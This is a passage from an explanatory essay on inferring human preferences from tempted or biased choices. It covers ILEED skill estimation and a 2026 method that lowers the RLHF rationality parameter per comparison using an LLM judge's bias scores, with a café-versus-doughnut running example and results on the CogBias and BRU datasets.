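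A person could instead rank examples of their own tempted behaviour at a calm moment. Even if they had never had a good week, the learner could infer from the ranking what made some weeks better than others, and extrapolate to behaviour better than any it had observed. The ranking would then be the trusted set, and the designer would need a reason to trust it, just as with choices made in advance.

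### Estimating skill without labels

ILEED, the method Beliaev and colleagues use to estimate demonstrators' skill, needs no scores or rankings. Since it treats a lack of skill as a drift towards random choice, we can write a demonstrator's café share in the running example as

$$e\,p + \frac{1-e}{2}$$

where $p$ is the best policy's café share and $e$ is the demonstrator's skill, between 0 and 1.

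Suppose three colleagues prefer the café on reflection but pick it only 30%, 40% and 45% of the time at noon. The model fits these shares perfectly if the best policy is always to eat doughnuts and the colleagues' skills are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the most tempted colleague gets the highest skill score.

If a fourth colleague chose reflectively and picked the café 75% of the time, and each person contributed the same number of meals, the model would fit best with the café as the better choice. If a fifth colleague picked the café 30% of the time, the model would favour doughnuts again and treat the reflective colleague as choosing at random.

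### Lowering the assumed rationality of biased comparisons

A recent method tries to detect bias in each comparison separately. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use it when training a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. Most reward models assume the same rationality parameter, $\alpha$, for every comparison. Horter and colleagues ask a second language model, the judge, for the probability $D$ that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

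$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\alpha$ falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset, they used $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$. A comparison with $D = 0.2$ has an $\alpha$ of 0.998, and one with $D = 0.6$ has an $\alpha$ of 0.002, so it has almost no effect on the reward model.

The larger dataset, CogBias, contains about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases after the researchers excluded stereotyping. The smaller one, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases. One question describes Linda, a former philosophy student and activist, and asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first.

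For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer with a biased one. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as better in most comparisons, usually three out of four. They then used the reward model to train a language model and tested it on new questions. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time on CogBias.

| Correct to biased preferences in training | Correct answers, fixed $\alpha$ | Correct answers, adjusted $\alpha$ |
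|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When 75% of the comparisons were biased, using a fixed $\alpha$ produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ equally for all comparisons, or setting it at random, didn't help. On BRU, 49% of answers were correct with the adjusted method, compared with about 10% with fixed $\alpha$. However, the BRU test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original language model was not statistically significant.

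The method works because it assesses the chosen answer as well as the situation. When Horter and colleagues used a version for BRU that lowered $\alpha$ based only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, 9.4% of the model's answers were correct, no better than with fixed $\alpha$. A version based only on the chosen answer reached 54.6%.

The running example shows why lowering $\alpha$ for a whole situation can fail. If a learner sees only tempted choices and assumes $\alpha = 1$, it infers that the doughnut shop's reward is 0.85 higher. If it assumes $\alpha = 0.5$, the inferred difference doubles to 1.69, because a less reliable person would need a stronger preference to pick doughnuts 70% of the time. Adding the 50 reflective choices with $\alpha = 1$ helps only if the learner sets $\alpha$ below about 0.07 for the 950 tempted choices, which means treating them as almost random.

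Assessing each chosen option avoids this problem, but the judge's $D$ values then largely determine the answer. Suppose the judge gives a $D$ of 0.6 to doughnut choices and 0.2 to café choices. With Horter and colleagues' settings, a learner given only tempted choices would infer that the café's reward is almost 6 higher than the doughnut shop's, although the true difference is 1.10. If the judge swapped the two values, perhaps because it treated café choices as attempts to appear virtuous, the learner would infer that the doughnut shop's reward is about 7.5 higher.

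Horter and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, they rose by at most one point. The adjustment still helped on average when they added random errors to the judge's scores, but this check only recalculated $\alpha$, without training new models.

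The judge for CogBias was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, and for some biases it tended to identify the wrong answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in total, to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. This uses a small trusted set efficiently, because a judge that is right only 30% of the time about a bias has a 95% chance of being right on fewer than half of 20 examples, which is enough to show that its scores need reversing.

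It is less clear how well the method would work with real raters, because all the biased preferences came from a simulation. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defend the practice by limiting it to errors that psychologists have long studied. The Linda question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, but a judge assessing a doughnut bought at noon has no such answer to check against. Giving the judge 20 labelled examples would only show it what the labeller counts as a mistake.
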